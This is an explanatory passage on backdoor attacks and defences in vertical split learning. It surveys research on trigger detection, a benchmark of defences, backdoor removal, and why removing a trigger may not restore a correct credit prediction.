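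Compression might reduce it. In *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026), clients multiply each embedding by a fixed random matrix before sending it, which can shrink it from 4,096 numbers to 128. The paper reports that the network keeps more than 95% of its accuracy. The multiplication approximately preserves the distances between embeddings, so a filter that relies on distances could still work. The method also trains clients to produce similar embeddings for samples of the same class, and the paper suggests that the clearer separation between classes could help a server detect attacks. A malicious client can skip that part of the training, but honest clients' embeddings would still be more uniform, so poisoned ones might stand out more.

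### Detecting the trigger when it is used

A server that missed the poisoning can still try to recognise a trigger when the attacker uses it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (December 2025) describe a detector for this in *General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning*. It calculates how likely a sample is to contain a trigger from two measures, class activation probability and class activation contribution. These draw on the link between triggered samples and the target label, and on differences in how the network responds to clean and triggered samples. The researchers report high detection accuracy on both images and tabular data.

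The earlier credit model shows why such differences arise. The shop's trigger for a defaulter might contribute $+5$ against the bank's $-2$, so the prediction depends entirely on the shop. If the server replaces the shop's embedding with an ordinary one, the prediction changes.

But the same can happen without an attack, because vertical split learning is meant to use facts that only one party has, and sometimes those facts should determine the prediction. To tell an honest $+5$ from a trigger, the server needs to know what the shop's honest embeddings look like.

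Zhao and colleagues criticise this requirement. They examined VFLIP, the December 2025 detector and two other defences designed for vertical learning, and found that all four rely, explicitly or implicitly, on clean reference embeddings. A server that suspects one of its clients has no obvious way to get them. The original tests of these defences mostly used ordinary data sets divided artificially among the clients, and none used data that different organisations would naturally hold, such as separate sensor readings.

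SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL calculate their reference points from the embeddings they receive, so they replace this assumption with one of a clean majority. Neither is among the eight defences in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark.

Their benchmark also shows how much the apparent value of a defence depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10 without a defence, the additive trigger succeeded 76% of the time in Dou and colleagues' tests and 92% of the time in ProtoGuard-SL's. In the benchmark, which uses the same settings for all attacks, it succeeded 10% of the time, no better than chance, so reducing it to 6% would not show that a defence works. Other attacks worked much better in the same benchmark, and two of them reached 88% and 92% on CIFAR-10.

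Some triggers are still easy to spot. Zhao and colleagues looked at an attack that keeps its triggered embeddings no larger than the largest clean ones. Clean embeddings of that size are rare, so a server that flags anything above the 99th percentile would catch the trigger, but it would also wrongly flag about one clean sample in a hundred.

### Removing the backdoor and restoring the answer

The server can also try to remove a backdoor from a trained network. In *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (2025), Chen et al. first use clustering to construct plausible triggers for the class that seems to be the target. They then retrain the final layer to stop responding to those triggers, while keeping certain internal statistics close to their earlier values. The defence doesn't need access to the whole network or all the data, and they report success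 against attacks with and without false labels. Zhao and colleagues object that it assumes a single target label, so it doesn't suit cases where an attacker has planted triggers for several labels.

A server in a U-shaped relay would have difficulty using this approach because it has neither the labels nor the final layers. It would need a client's help, and it might not know which clients to trust.

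Stopping a trigger also doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. Zhao and colleagues found that several defences that are supposed to restore the original answer do so poorly. These defences stop the network from predicting the attacker's target label, but its new answer is often wrong too.

In vertical split learning, the server may be unable to fully undo a backdoor even when it detects the trigger. Suppose an applicant looks reliable in the bank's records, which contribute $+2$ to the repayment score, but the shop knows of many unpaid bills and would honestly contribute $-6$. A malicious shop sends its trigger instead. If the server deletes the trigger, only the bank's $+2$ remains, and the network still predicts repayment. The server could estimate the missing embedding from the bank's data, but those data contain no sign of the unpaid bills.
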